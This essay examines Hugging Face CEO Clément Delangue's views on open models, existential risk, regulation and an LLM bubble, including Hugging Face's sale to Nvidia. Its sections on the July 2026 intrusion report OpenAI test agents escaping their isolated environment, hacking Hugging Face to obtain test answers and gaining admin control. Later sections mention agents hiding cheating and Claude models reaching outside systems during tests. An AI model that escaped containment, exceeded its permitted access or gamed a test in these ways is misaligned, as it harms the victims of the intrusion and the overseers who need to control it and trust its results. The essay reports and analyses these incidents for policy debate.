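# Clément Delangue's public views on AGI, existential risk and an LLM bubble

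## Who Delangue is and what Hugging Face stands to gain

Clément Delangue is the French co-founder and chief executive of Hugging Face, the largest platform for sharing open artificial intelligence (AI) models. He argues that warnings of AI catastrophe help the companies that keep their models private, that concentrated power is the greater danger, and that the market has overvalued large language models (LLMs) rather than AI as a whole. LLMs are trained on very large amounts of text to predict and produce language, and are the basis of chatbots such as ChatGPT.

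Delangue started Hugging Face in 2016 with Julien Chaumond and Thomas Wolf. All three were French and living in New York, and they named it after the hugging-face emoji, as Forlini (2026) recounted in Fortune. People upload models they have trained to the site, where others can find, download and adapt them. A hospital researcher who wants software to sort chest X-rays, for instance, can look for a model that does something similar and train it further on the hospital's own scans. By September 2026, more than 18 million people were using the platform to share over 3 million models and 500,000 datasets, according to Huang (2026) in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*.

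Delangue has also taken his case to politicians, attending the closed-door AI Insight Forum on Capitol Hill in September 2023. In *Hugging Face CEO on What Comes After Transformers*, Palazzolo described him as a loud voice in the fight over whether companies should keep their models private.

That fight is about who holds a model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open model, such as GLM 5.2 from the Beijing company Z.ai, though its maker doesn't have to release the training data or the code. A firm with enough hardware can run GLM 5.2 on its own servers without Z.ai seeing what it does with the model. A closed lab keeps the weights of its strongest models private and sells access to the models, as OpenAI does with GPT-5.6 Sol. Customers use a closed model through an API, the interface that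 carries their requests to the provider's computers. An insurer that wants summaries of its claims letters, for example, sends each letter to OpenAI and pays by the amount of text.

A provider that offers its model through an API can refuse a request, cut off a customer or withdraw the model. Nobody has that power over an open model once it is released. Perrigo (2026) explained in the Time article *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* that users can sometimes remove an open model's guardrails and that tracing every downloaded copy is close to impossible. Perrigo also gave the common estimate that open models trail the best closed ones by three to six months.

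Much of the argument concerns systems that do not exist yet. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. A single such system could, for example, keep a company's accounts, draft its contracts and write its software as well as the present staff. Existential risk is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future, for example if an AI system copied itself beyond its operators' reach and no government could ever shut it down. People who worry about this tend to worry about open models too, because a release cannot be undone. Delangue, by contrast, told the Financial Times, in a remark quoted by the venture firm Betaworks, that open models help to fight concentration of power, which he called "the biggest risk in AI".

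### How the company earns money

Most people who use Hugging Face pay nothing. The company sells subscriptions, mostly to businesses, that add private storage, access controls and support, and it rents out computing power for customers to run the models they choose. In *Hugging Face's CEO on Open Source AI*, a July 2026 interview for the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, Delangue, Jaffee and Puccini (2026) discussed the company passing $100 million in annual recurring revenue. A month or so later the figure was about $150 million, and Delangue had said the company was close to profitability, according to Artificial Studio (2026), which relayed reports by The Information and TechCrunch.

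So Hugging Face does well when many organisations pick, adapt and run models for themselves, and badly if they all send their work to one closed lab's API.

Several of Delangue's views would help this business if people widely believed them. The most direct is his defence of open models, since a government that agreed with him would leave them legal. Perrigo cites an Axios report of 20 July 2026 that the Trump administration was considering a ban on top Chinese models, which could remove from the platform some of the strongest models it hosts. Delangue's case for specialised models, which are usually smaller and which developers build or tune for one kind of task, would also help, because a company that uses twenty of them needs somewhere to find, compare and run them. In the July interview he argued for competition over consolidation, and for routing, which means sending each piece of work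 to whichever model suits it. His claim of an LLM bubble fits the same business, because a single closed model that did everything well would leave most companies with little reason to visit a model library.

Delangue may still be right on every one of these points, and he may have built an open platform because he already believed in openness. But because Hugging Face stands to gain if others accept his views, his own confidence should count for little as evidence, especially when he predicts where customers will spend their money. Closed labs have the opposite interest, and their statements call for the same caution.

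### The July 2026 intrusion

In July 2026, a group of AI agents, which are models set up to act on computers over many steps instead of only answering questions, broke into part of Hugging Face's internal systems. SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack* dates the break-in to the weekend of 11 July. The company made it public on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). It said the intruder had accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several of the credentials that its services use. It had found no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets, and its checks of the software it publishes came back clean. It was still working out whether the intruder had touched any customer's or partner's data. At that point nobody at the company knew whose model had carried out the break-in.

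Five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own. Its researchers had been using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, could hack. For the test, they had turned down the safeguards that normally make a model refuse such work. The models were supposed to stay inside an isolated environment, but they found a way onto the internet, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in to get them. OpenAI described the models as "hyperfocused" on solving the test. No one had told them to attack Hugging Face, and Perrigo reported that OpenAI's staff did not know about the attack for several days.

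Later accounts made the intrusion look more serious than the first disclosure had. The News International's *New details show how far the OpenAI hack went* (2026) summarises Hugging Face's forensic timeline, which covers about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, with no human involvement. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, adds that the agents gained administrator control over parts of the internal systems, including the ability to change private source code. On 28 July, OpenAI acknowledged that its models had also got into four accounts on four other online services in the process.

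Perrigo wrote that AI safety advocates had long worried about this kind of "warning shot". The incident shows, on a small scale, part of what they fear, because a system acted outside its operators' control and did real damage. But the system's aim was narrow, and Hugging Face's staff stopped it.

How Hugging Face stopped the intrusion matters for the argument about open models. The company detected the attack with its own monitoring, in which an LLM sorts security alerts. To analyze the attack log afterwards, its staff first tried leading closed models through their APIs (Claude Opus and Fable, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*). The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and the safeguards could not tell a defender from an attacker. The staff then ran GLM 5.2, a Chinese model, on the company's own machines. Hugging Face reported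 that the analysis took hours instead of the usual days and that it kept the stolen credentials in-house. Time's article overstates GLM 5.2's role by saying the company needed it to detect the intrusion.

Hugging Face itself drew a modest lesson in July, that defenders should have a capable model ready that they can run themselves. It added that this was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". The company also fixed the weaknesses that had let the agents in, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials, hired outside investigators and reported the matter to law enforcement.

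OpenAI tightened its internal controls, slowing its research somewhat, and shut down the prototype, which it said it had never meant to release. It added Hugging Face to its trusted access programme, which lets approved defenders use its models for security work. It also asked METR and Redwood Research, which study the behaviour of AI models, for an outside assessment.

In a comment printed in OpenAI's announcement, Delangue thanked the company for its collaboration and took the incident as proof that "AI safety won't be solved by any single company working in secret". Constantin (2026), in *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI*, reported on 27 July that he also wanted the full record of what the agents had done and $100 million worth of computing power, about two thirds of what Hugging Face was earning in a year. OpenAI had agreed to neither at the time. Delangue chose not to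 sue and called for "radical transparency", according to TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack*. By the end of September, OpenAI still faced a lawsuit over the intrusion, which asks a court to stop the company's agents from hacking again. OpenAI says the suit has no merit, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*.

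### The sale to Nvidia

The intrusion quickly became an argument for open models, and Nvidia, the dominant AI chipmaker, was among those who made it most forcefully. On 24 July many technology companies signed an open letter urging the US government not to ban open models. Three days later Nvidia led dozens of companies into an alliance to build open tools for cyber defence, citing Hugging Face's experience as the reason. Anthropic, a closed lab, did not join, though its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he would not support a ban on open models.

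On 3 September Nvidia announced that it would buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Both men have said that Delangue approached Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive. His stated reason, quoted by The Stack, was that Hugging Face needed "more compute, more support... more visibility". There were other bidders. In late 2025 Hugging Face had turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia to stay independent, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Artificial Studio. That investment would have valued the company at $7 billion. The sale price is nearly double that, and Stanciuc (2026) calculates in *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn* that it is about 86 times annual revenue.

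The deal sits awkwardly with Delangue's warning about concentrated power, since it would put the main library of open models in the hands of one of the world's most valuable companies. Much therefore depends on what Nvidia has promised. Huang wrote that:

- Hugging Face will remain an open platform for the whole AI ecosystem;
- it will go on supporting open models from every maker;
- it will keep working with other companies' chips and cloud services;
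- nobody will have to use Nvidia's hardware to build on the platform or to run models through it.

Nvidia has a commercial reason to keep at least some of this openness. Lambert (2026), in *Open-source AI without Jensen*, explains that the company does not want AI concentrated among a few very large customers who could design their own chips and reduce its profits. Open models spread the demand for chips across many more buyers. That motive supports openness to models more than openness to rival chips, which would work against Nvidia's interests. Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) raised the same concern, that Nvidia might use the platform to steer developers towards its own products.

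The sale had not closed by mid-November 2026. It is due to close in the first half of 2027, according to Inside the Suits' *NVIDIA buys Hugging Face* (2026), a page that tracks the promises. Three of the promises also appear in the notice that Nvidia filed with the US securities regulator, but the promise not to require Nvidia's hardware does not appear there and rests on Huang's statements. Even the three in the filing are information for investors, not a contract that developers can enforce.

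Huang resigned on 12 November after press reports about his private life, ten weeks after he announced the purchase, so he is no longer there to keep his word. Wright (2026), in *What Does Nvidia Have to Say About Jensen Huang?*, found the company unwilling to discuss him on its earnings call the next week. Colette Kress, the finance chief, is running Nvidia while the board looks for a successor, according to the technology analyst Nick Patience.

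Begeek's *Hugging Face au cœur des incertitudes autour de Nvidia* (2026) reported that Delangue spoke of a sad day after Huang's resignation. Le Monde Informatique's *Hugging Face défend l’IA open source après le départ de Jensen Huang* (2026) reported that he restated his commitment to open-source AI. Others were more pessimistic. Lambert called the resignation a major setback for open models in the United States and expects the money Huang had been putting into them to dry up. The Financial Times judged that closed labs could come out stronger, according to Slashdot's *Jensen Huang's Fall Hits 'Open' Models In Boost to Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). If that is right, Delangue has tied his platform to Nvidia, whose enthusiasm for open models may have depended a good deal on Huang.

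## Do warnings of extinction serve closed labs?

Delangue makes three claims when he argues against warnings of AI catastrophe:

- The warnings serve closed labs, because they advertise the labs' products and invite rules that favour large companies.
- Concentrated power is the biggest risk from AI.
- Defenders are safer when everyone has access to open models.

One can accept any of these and reject the others. For instance, a government could believe that labs exaggerate the danger to impress investors and still want to restrict open models that help people make weapons.

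Delangue was already arguing for openness as a check on power in June 2023. He testified to the US House science committee that open AI gave universities, non-profits and policymakers the means to counterbalance large private companies. The harms he listed then were mostly everyday ones, such as bias and misinformation. He emphasized security much more after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

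Delangue presented the newer version to the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*, described it as the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. The other speakers included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Yoshua Bengio, an AI scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), Delangue named the biggest risk as the "asymmetry of powerful AI", meaning unequal access between attackers and defenders, and between a handful of companies or countries and everyone else. He added that science-fiction imagery and talk of AI systems as if they were people could increase public fear and should not drive decisions.

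### Doom marketing

Critics call warnings of catastrophe "doom marketing" when they think the warnings also advertise a lab's product. A company that warns that its next model might escape human control also implies that the model will be extremely capable. A bank that wants software to detect fraud may conclude that the lab is ahead of its rivals, and an investor may want a stake in technology that seems about to change the world. The warning also makes the lab look like a responsible owner of something dangerous.

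This suspicion came up again in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, quoted his charge that the companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Superintelligence means AI far more capable than any person. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher still at Anthropic, then publicly backed him. Hubinger put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10% and said Anthropic still had no plan for keeping a superintelligence under human control.

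Anthropic was weeks away from a stock market listing that could value it at $2 trillion. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that many people read Hubinger's post as either calculated fear marketing by Anthropic or a terrible communications blunder. Delangue joined the argument on 11 September with a post on X about Coxon. Everyeye.it's *Davvero l'IA è un rischio esistenziale?* (2026) presented the post as a disagreement with Elon Musk over whether AI is an existential risk.

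Hubinger's post would be odd marketing. Just before the company asked the public to buy shares, Hubinger told its customers and investors that it had no answer to the worst thing its product might do. Coxon also denied the charge, writing "This is not a marketing stunt" in posts that The Washington Times (2026) quoted. He added that many executives and senior researchers sound calmer in the press than in private.

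If the warnings were mainly advertising, executives should sound more alarmed in public than in private, but Coxon reports the opposite. His account alone can't settle the question, but internal messages could, if a court case or an investigation made them public. Even if researchers' fears are sincere, a lab's sales staff could still profit from them.

Some people who give these warnings have no model to sell. Axios notes that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for work on neural networks and left Google in 2023, has put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 10% to 20%. Musk, who does own a lab, has gone as high as 20%. These figures are personal judgments, and nobody has a reliable method for producing them, so they are weak evidence of how large the risk is. They are still good evidence that the fear is not confined to people selling closed models.

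Bengio addressed this suspicion at the Security Council. According to Stanciuc, he acknowledged that many people think the warnings are a stunt, but replied that independent experts had validated the behaviour behind them. He said that in the preceding months AI agents had escaped containment, launched coordinated cyberattacks and changed their answers to hide cheating. These incidents support the claim that companies can't fully control their agents. They are much weaker evidence for a forecast of extinction within ten years, because an agent that breaks into a company is still far less capable than one that can kill everyone and that nobody can stop.

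Newton (2026), in *The AI safety vibe shift*, accepted that people can reasonably accuse AI companies of marketing, shifting blame and regulatory capture, but still thought the companies' warnings deserved a serious hearing. Newton disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic, and Delangue, who plays the warnings down, has an interest in open models. These motives don't make either man wrong, but they are reasons to check what both say against other evidence. That evidence includes several incidents that the labs would surely have preferred to avoid.

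### Rules that large companies can afford

Regulatory capture occurs when firms shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage. It can happen through costs alone. Suppose a government required $20 million of safety testing before anyone released a powerful model. Anthropic took in $11.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to *达里奥称Anthropic可能成为全球唯一公司，马斯克回应* (瓦砾村夫, 2026). At that rate, it would take in the cost of the tests in about four hours, while a university group probably couldn't pay for them at all.

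Makers of open models have a further problem if a law holds developers responsible for what users do, because unlike closed labs, they can't cut off someone who tries to write malware.

Other well-known figures in AI share Delangue's view. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research group Google Brain, told the Australian Financial Review in October 2023 that some large technology companies were spreading fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with open source. The same month, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of lobbying for regulatory capture.

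Ng and LeCun make stronger claims than Delangue's argument requires. Ng has said he can't see how AI would cause extinction, and LeCun has argued that LLMs can't really plan or understand the physical world. LeCun's point about planning looks weaker after the July intrusion, in which agents built on LLMs took thousands of steps over several days towards a goal. Delangue's argument about asymmetry would still hold if LeCun were wrong about planning, because more capable systems would make unequal access matter more.

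AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin organisation that investigates automated decisions, dislikes talk of extinction because it draws attention away from harm that people suffer now, for example when software wrongly flags someone for benefit fraud. It agrees with Delangue about the warnings, but it wants strong regulation of AI and so often opposes him on what governments should do.

At the Security Council, the closed labs asked for rules that would bind them too. According to Xinhua, Altman said companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can keep them safe and under control, and he wanted common standards for measuring what models can do. Amodei proposed an agreement against using AI to develop biological weapons, and global standards for testing models. In Xinhua's report, neither proposed a ban on open models. Their proposals could still raise costs for small developers,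 depending on whom the tests covered and who paid for them.

Bengio, who sells no AI, made the strongest demand, calling for governments to license frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. His independence is a good answer to the charge that warnings of doom are marketing, but it doesn't address the worry about regulatory capture. A licence could protect closed labs from competition even if everyone who argued for it were sincere. The economist Bruce Yandle called this kind of situation "bootleggers and Baptists", after the American illegal liquor sellers and preachers who both supported laws against Sunday alcohol sales.

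According to 瓦砾村夫, Amodei called the reasoning that regulation means capture, and capture means concentrated power, an oversimplified picture of the world. He is right that the result depends on how governments write the rules. They could exempt models below some level of capability, or pay to test models that universities release. Readers can check Delangue's claim about a particular law by looking at who lobbied for which clause, what compliance costs a small developer, and whether fewer new companies and open models appear after the law takes effect.

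Some of the pressure for regulation also comes from people whose employers would lose sales. BetaKit's *Are AI labs "gambling with our lives"?* (2026) reported that more than 1,000 employees of top AI companies had asked the US government during the summer to pace the technology's development. A slowdown that bound every developer equally could protect the leading labs from competitors, but it would also delay the income they expect from new products.

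### Concentrated power or loss of control

The best argument for putting concentrated power ahead of extinction is that the concern doesn't depend on guesses about future machines. A few companies already decide who may use the strongest models and for which purposes. If most businesses, schools and ministries come to depend on those models, the companies will be able to set prices, withdraw access and influence what people read. Governments could pressure the companies to use these powers.

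Closed labs say they share this fear. In August 2026 the investor Gavin Baker said on the All-In podcast that people he trusted had heard Amodei say Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher, called the story completely false and said the concentration of economic power was one of the company's greatest worries, according to 瓦砾村夫. Baker's story is second-hand and he doubted the prediction would come true, so it is poor evidence of what Amodei wants. Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) reported that Altman told the Security Council that labs in San Francisco must not make the most important decisions alone. Promises like these are easy to make, but a lab that meant them could accept limits on its own size or give outsiders a real vote.

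Nearly everyone in this argument agrees that concentration of power is dangerous, but they disagree about whether it is the greatest danger. The cognitive scientist Joscha Bach has disputed Delangue's ranking. Bengio named concentration of power as one of three major threats, alongside catastrophic misuse and loss of control over AI systems.

One reason to rank loss of control above concentrated power is that nobody can recover from extinction, whereas courts, voters and competitors have broken up monopolies before. Someone who ranks concentrated power first has to believe either that loss of control is very unlikely or that concentrated power might also be permanent. Delangue's ranking would be easy to defend if the probability of losing control were one in a million, but very hard to defend at Hubinger's figure of over 10%. The idea that concentrated power might be permanent isn't absurd,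 since a ruler whose police and army were machines would no longer need soldiers who were willing to obey. But then the danger of concentration depends on very capable AI, which people who fear extinction also assume.

The remedies can also conflict. Bengio told the Council that the labs' race was a choice: "They've told us they would slow down if they could. They can." BetaKit reported that Coxon hoped the Hugging Face intrusion would make labs more willing to agree on a slower pace. Such an agreement might lower the risk of losing control, but it would also give a few companies a joint say over how fast everyone else gets new technology. Delangue's concern about power is a good reason to involve governments and outside experts when labs make such agreements.

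Evidence on the two dangers will probably build up gradually. For concentration, the useful signs are prices, the number of companies that can train a strong model, and whether open models stay within a few months of closed ones. For loss of control, the useful sign is whether escapes become rarer as labs improve their safeguards or more serious as models become more capable.

### What the July intrusion says about each

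In his first interview after the intrusion, on CNN on 31 July, Delangue said everyone should remember the attack was a crime. Novak (2026), in *Hugging Face Doesn’t Want to Sue OpenAI. It Does Want $100 Million*, reported that the computing power Delangue wanted from OpenAI was meant to help Hugging Face's community build cyber defences. Delangue had also asked for the agents' traces, the step-by-step record of what they did. At the Security Council, he proposed a general rule requiring such traces to be shared. Security staff elsewhere could then study how the agents got out and close the same gaps in their own systems.

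His other lesson was about who has access to the tools. When Hugging Face's staff asked closed models to analyse the attack log, the providers' safeguards blocked them, so they used an open model instead. Goodtech's *« Le danger, c'est l'asymétrie »* (2026), a report on his speech from a site that favours open source, exaggerated this. It said the open model directed the response and the agents took 17,600 actions in a few hours. By Hugging Face's account, the attack lasted four and a half days and staff used the open model to analyse the log.

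The escape and the break-in were a failure of control, and publishing the models' weights would not have prevented either. Unequal access to tools mattered afterwards, when the defenders needed help and the closed models refused. Delangue's "asymmetry" therefore explains why the attack was harder to respond to, but not why it happened.

Stanciuc also lists an incident in May involving OpenAI's agents and RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages, and four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models reached real outside systems during tests. Musk thought the main lesson was loss of control. 观点新媒体's *马斯克谈AI危险性 建议竞品厂商互相测试对方模型* (2026) reports him saying that more or less any sufficiently intelligent model seems to want to break out of its limits, and that competing labs should test each other's models as soon as possible. A handful of incidents can't support such a broad claim about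 intelligent models, but his proposal fits Delangue's view that no company should be the only judge of its own safety.

Sharing traces would also help with control, since outsiders could spot dangerous behaviour that a lab had missed or kept quiet about. But it is risky, because a full trace of a successful attack contains working attack commands and perhaps stolen passwords. A sensible rule would let victims repair their systems and remove secrets before anyone published the trace.

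### Open models as a defence

The July case is a good example of what Delangue means when he says openness protects people. A hospital under cyberattack can't wait for a provider to decide whether its questions look suspicious. With a model on its own machines, it can start responding at once and keep patient records and passwords on site.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, argues that rules exempting open models cannot address catastrophic misuse. If a law made every closed lab refuse to help with dangerous viruses but left open models alone, someone who wanted to make such a virus would download an open model, remove its safeguards and work in private. The law would mainly restrict people who were never going to make one. This objection matters only once open models can give real help with mass harm, but if they trail the best closed models by three to six months,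 they will reach that point soon after the closed ones do.

Defenders would have the same models as attackers. That is a fairly good answer for software, because a company can sometimes install a fix within hours of learning about a weakness, but a much weaker one for biology, where a new vaccine takes months to make and distribute even if a model designs it in a day. Delangue's evidence comes from a cyberattack he experienced. His argument is strong for that kind of danger but doesn't carry over easily to biological weapons, which Amodei chose as his main example of misuse at the Security Council.

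Closed labs can also give vetted defenders access with fewer restrictions, as OpenAI did for Hugging Face after the intrusion. That would deal with the refusals in July without giving every attacker the same tool. But the lab would decide who counts as a defender, and a well-known American company may get approval sooner than a small clinic in Kenya. One success, reported by a company that distributes open models, is too little evidence to show which approach protects more people. Researchers would need to compare how quickly defenders recover with open models and with vetted access, and count the attacks carried out with each kind of model.

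### Whether existing law is enough

Delangue doesn't want a large new system of regulation. On 17 September, Bolt (2026) reported in *Even After an AI Cyberattack, Hugging Face’s CEO Says We Doesn’t Need*, on the conservative site Townhall, that Delangue thinks existing cyber laws are probably sufficient to govern AI. Six days later, at the UN, Delangue suggested mandatory trace-sharing, which would need a new rule in most countries. The two positions are consistent if he means that existing law can punish break-ins and that governments need to add only a duty to disclose.

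The intrusion makes even the first part doubtful. The main American law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, is aimed at people who intentionally enter a computer without permission, and nobody at OpenAI told the agents to enter Hugging Face's computers. Bengio was more careful than Delangue when he said that the agents' actions "would be crimes if committed by a human". A victim could still sue OpenAI for negligence. But Delangue chose not to sue, and Novak took him as hinting that Hugging Face wasn't big enough to fight the leading AI companies in court. If a company that Nvidia agreed to buy for almost $13 billion feels too small to sue, most other victims will too.

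A duty to share traces also works only if investigators know who ran the agents. OpenAI had its own records, recognised its models and came forward. If an anonymous person had run an open model on rented machines, investigators might not have found anyone to ask for the traces. Delangue's proposal would therefore work better on closed labs than on people who misuse the open models that his platform distributes.

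## One general model or many specialised ones: AGI and the LLM bubble

Delangue's belief that existing law can mostly cope with AI fits his description of it as a new kind of software. In *China, Robotics, & Open-Source AI* (2025), an interview for the podcast Relentless, he said that companies that oversell AI make people think of Terminator. He preferred the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's term "Software 2.0", for programs that developers train on data instead of writing line by line. In May 2026 he told Turing Post, a newsletter on AI, that AI is "not some self-conscious entity governing itself".

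Delangue doesn't define AGI in any of these remarks or say when it might arrive. The remarks don't rule it out either, because a system could do most intellectual work without being conscious. The closest thing to a forecast is the phrase "years away from AI being autonomous" in the title of an undated interview with the podcast 20VC, on which Deciphr published notes. But podcast titles often simplify what the guest said, and "autonomous" can mean many things, at least one of which applies to the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July.

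Delangue believes AI can do a great deal. Olivier Pomel, CEO of the software company Datadog and an early investor in Hugging Face, recalled in *Fireside Chat with Datadog CEO Olivier Pomel* (2026) that around the start of 2020 Delangue was already saying that language was solved and AI would disrupt everything.

Delangue appears to doubt that one system will do everyone's work. He told Relentless that he expects millions of specialised models, with every organisation having its own, much as organisations now write their own code. This is a prediction about what people will use, so it could come true even if a lab built AGI, but AGI would make it much less likely. A system that could do most intellectual work could also do the work of most specialised models, which would then have to be cheaper, faster or more private to compete.

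### The claim and its restatement

On 18 November 2025, at an Axios event in New York, Delangue said the AI bubble was really an LLM bubble, according to Axios' *The AI bubble is actually an LLM bubble, Hugging Face CEO says* (2025). In a bubble, investors push prices far above what future profits can justify, and the prices later collapse. He thought the LLM bubble "might be bursting next year", according to Axios' *"Bubble" misses AI's capacity for change, investors say* (2025), but he called LLMs "just a subset of AI". He thought AI for biology, chemistry, images, audio and video was only beginning.

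Delangue complained that investors had put too much money behind the idea that a single model trained with enormous computing power could solve every problem for every company. He told Relentless that if he were starting a company now, he would work on biology or chemistry, where new models predict how cells and molecules behave and where he thinks people invest too little. He didn't think AI as a whole was in a bubble. People had used it for years in search engines and social media without talking about it much, and he saw the excitement after ChatGPT as public perception catching up.

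Delangue argued that many tasks need only a smaller, cheaper model. His example was a bank's customer support chatbot, which has to answer questions about accounts but doesn't need to explain the meaning of life.

Suppose the bank handles a million conversations a month. In each one, the model reads 4,000 tokens (pieces of words), including the bank's instructions, and writes 500. The prices below are illustrative assumptions, since real prices vary a lot between providers and change often.

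| | Frontier model through an API | Small open model on rented servers |
|---|---|---|
| Price per million tokens read | $5 | $0.10 |
| Price per million tokens written | $25 | $0.40 |
| Monthly cost of reading | $20,000 | $400 |
| Monthly cost of writing | $12,500 | $200 |
| Monthly total | $32,500 | $600 |

The small model is about 54 times cheaper and saves the bank roughly $380,000 a year. But the bank also has to pay people to tune, test and maintain the model, and two engineers' salaries could use up the whole saving. A bank with ten times as many customers would save $3.8 million and might still need only two engineers.

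Accuracy matters even more than volume. If every conversation the chatbot fails to resolve goes to an employee, at a cost of $5, then 6,380 extra failures a month, only 0.64% of conversations, would cancel the saving. So Delangue's example works well when there are a great many routine questions and the small model handles them almost as reliably as the large one. Tuning the small model on the bank's past conversations could make it that reliable.

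The example is weaker as an argument against closed labs, because they sell small models too. A bank that fully accepted Delangue's reasoning could still buy its small model from OpenAI.

Delangue restated the claim on 14 May 2026, in *Hugging Face's Clem Delangue on Open Source AI and the LLM Bubble* (2026). He now placed the possible bubble in "large language models distributed behind APIs". He pointed to the building of "crazy data centers" and said that revenue was growing fast but margins were uncertain. He was also unsure whether the companies had a moat, a lasting advantage over competitors.

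In this narrower, more cautious version, Delangue left out open LLMs, which Hugging Face distributes, and described "maybe a risk" of too much investment. He gave no new date for a crash, saying only "we'll see what happens in the next few months". His claim became more precise about who would lose money but harder to prove wrong.

Either version could be right about prices even if general models keep improving. Specialised models could take a large share of the market without a crash if demand for AI grew fast enough.

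### Are LLM companies overvalued?

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about 12 times that of a year earlier, according to a securities filing that Fortune covered in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026). Quarterly growth slowed from about 144% to about 47%, but even the slower rate would more than quadruple revenue in a year if it lasted. The company had an operating loss of $567 million after an operating profit in the second quarter, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term contracts for computing power.

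OpenAI's position looks weaker. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (November 2026) that the company had almost tripled its revenue in a year but had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, so it was spending about two dollars for every dollar it took in. In December, Fortune cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's annualised revenue had stayed at about $50 billion for two months. OpenAI says it is still growing rapidly.

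Gary Marcus, a scientist and author who has long criticised LLMs, had partly agreed with Delangue in Axios' *Yes, AI is in a bubble. No, it's not just hype* (2025). He said LLMs were becoming a commodity, meaning a product that buyers choose mainly on price, and that "Nobody except Nvidia is making all that much money". Anthropic's second-quarter results are a counterexample, but they cover only one quarter, and OpenAI's losses still fit his description.

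The spending commitments are the best evidence for Delangue's worry. Anthropic's filing disclosed about $895 billion in commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, or around 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. That is manageable if sales keep growing quickly but could ruin the company if they level off. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had together committed more than $3 trillion by late October, according to a Bloomberg count reported by The Next Web. That total includes leases of up to 30 years and some commitments unrelated to AI.

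Valuations are harder to judge, because they depend on profits many years away. Before Anthropic's planned listing, investors discussed a valuation of $2 trillion, about 29 times its annualised third-quarter revenue. That is a very high price for a company that is losing money, but Nvidia agreed to pay about 86 times annual revenue for Hugging Face. Small companies often sell for higher multiples, and Nvidia had strategic reasons to buy this one. Still, if a high multiple were proof of a bubble, the Hugging Face deal would be proof of one in open models as well.

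A crash would also be difficult to confine to LLMs. In December 2025, the credit rating firm Moody's estimated that nearly two thirds of Oracle's future business commitments came from a single $300 billion contract with OpenAI, according to Axios. About half of Microsoft's order backlog also depended on OpenAI. If OpenAI couldn't pay, both companies would have less money for other kinds of AI.

The labs' spending could help the companies Delangue wants to help. Aaron Levie, chief executive of the software company Box, told Axios that the labs were constantly undercutting one another on price, which gave developers the benefit of hundreds of billions of dollars of investment. If the labs have built too many data centres, a start-up working on proteins could rent the spare machines cheaply.

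### Why falling shares don't settle it

AI shares fell sharply in the autumn of 2026. The Nasdaq Composite, an American share index with many technology companies, dropped 5.5% on 5 November, The Next Web reported. The PHLX index of chip shares fell by a quarter over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.

This fall happened within Delangue's time frame, but his claim was specifically that investors had overpaid for LLMs, not for AI in general. A chip index doesn't separate the two, because the same Nvidia chips can train a chatbot or a model that predicts the shape of a molecule. If investors sold LLMs and other kinds of AI equally, that would count against him.

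Investors had other reasons to sell. Reuters reported that they were worried about financing, returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow the building of data centres. Huang's resignation from Nvidia during the decline may have unsettled them further. Neither the election nor the resignation is evidence about whether a bank needs a frontier model.

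Delangue's view would have better support if customers began paying closed labs less while investment in specialised models held steady or rose. Anthropic's revenue was still growing fast in the third quarter, so this had not happened there. OpenAI's flat autumn might be an early sign of it, or OpenAI's customers might have moved to Anthropic.

### Will specialised models take the market?

Specialised models had hardly begun to take the closed labs' market, by Delangue's own estimate. He told Turing Post in May 2026 that 99% of AI workloads were calls to massive proprietary models. He hoped that big closed APIs would eventually handle only about 5% of tokens, with the rest going to specialised models and local ones, which run on the user's own device, but he gave no date. In June he told Pomel that perhaps 10% to 20% of AI work could run locally.

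He also said in June that a small local model could answer 71% of the questions people ask assistants such as ChatGPT each day. The number of questions is a poor guide to revenue, because an agent that spends an afternoon rewriting a company's software may use as many tokens as thousands of people asking for recipes. Closed labs could therefore keep most of their income even if local models took over most of the easy questions.

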